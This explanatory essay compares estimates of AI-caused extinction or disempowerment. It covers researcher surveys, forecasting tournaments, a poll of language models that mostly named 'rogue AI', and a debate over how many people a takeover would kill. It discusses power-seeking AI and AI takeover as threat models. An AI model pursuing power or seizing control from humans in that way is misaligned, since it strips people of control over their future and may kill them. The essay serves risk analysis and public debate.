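In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent.

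The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects AI to take over without killing anyone can give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. It also doesn't cover why the outcome would happen.

Survey estimates depend on who answers as well as what they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the main weaknesses of expert surveys as question wording, the choice of participants and the influence of numbers people have already seen. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question. People who attend an event about AI risk are more likely to worry about it. The Harvard audience also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number and saw slightly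 different wording.

Forecasting tournaments try to produce better estimates by recruiting people with a record of accurate predictions and having participants compare their reasons. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median "superforecaster" gave 0.4 percent. The superforecasters' record on questions settled within months or a few years is some reason to trust their judgment in general, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Both groups also answered before the rapid AI progress of the past four years.

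The newest results are from November 2026, when Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. The models' answers vary much less than the researchers' do, but this is weak evidence that they are right. 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

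Kauk also had the models choose a main cause. They picked "rogue AI" in 88 percent of answers, over a race between developers, accidents within organizations or deliberate misuse by people. This is closer to a question about the route to harm, but "rogue AI" covers systems that take a flawed goal to extremes, systems whose goals drift and systems that seek power, so it would include both a paperclip maximizer and an AI that wants to hurt people.

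The Delphi study has a similar limit, since its experts judged dangers such as cyberattacks and the concentration of power, not what would motivate an AI. A small online poll from the end of 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, separated mass death from a loss of power without mass death. The median answer was 15 percent for each, but only 12 people answered the question about deaths. No question in these surveys or tournaments covered whether people would die as a by-product, because killing them was expedient, or because an AI wanted them dead. On that, there is little besides Greenblatt's numbers and Christiano's ranking.

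### Does the difference change any decisions?

Greenblatt doesn't think even quite large disagreements about these numbers should change what most people do, such as whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people on average, or whether extinction is 10 or 90 percent likely. Even if a takeover killed nobody, people would lose control of their future, and he thinks that future would probably be much worse. Christiano agrees that a risk of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and says the exact figure hardly affects how much he cares about AI risk.

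This depends on how bad a bloodless takeover would be. Let b be its badness compared with a takeover that kills everyone, and let D be the share of people who die. The total badness is then

b + (1 − b)D

For someone who thinks losing control is nearly as bad as extinction (b = 0.9), raising D from 25 to 90 percent increases the badness only from 0.93 to 0.99. For someone who mainly wants people to stay alive (b = 0.1), the same change raises it from 0.33 to 0.91. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered another question in *Quick polls on AGI doom* didn't count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it shows that Greenblatt's weighting is far from universal, even among people who follow the subject.

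The best argument against Greenblatt concerns honesty. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is almost certain, when the real chance is closer to a half, would scare them into supporting a cause for false reasons. He compares this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies that he is misleading anyone. He thinks every plausible future after an AI takeover involves something he would count as death, and he suspects that on reflection most people care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

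The commenter is right that the number matters, even if it changes nobody's view of whether to prevent a takeover. People deciding how much risk to accept, or whether to support a costly pause in AI development, are entitled to know which outcome they are trying to avoid. If the critic's 10 to 15 percent is nearer the truth, it would be just as misleading to promise them that an AI in power would probably spare them.

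The estimates also affect how much it is worth spending to protect people during a takeover, for example with shelters or defenses against pandemics. In Greenblatt's model, the takeover itself kills an average of 25 percent of people in the 85 percent of futures where expansion doesn't kill everyone. Perfect protection from the takeover could therefore save up to about 21 percent of humanity. If the critic is right and almost no AI has a reason to spare people, expansion leaves survivors in only 10 to 15 percent of futures. The same protection would then save at most about 4 percent, because everyone else it protected would die later, when the factories spread.
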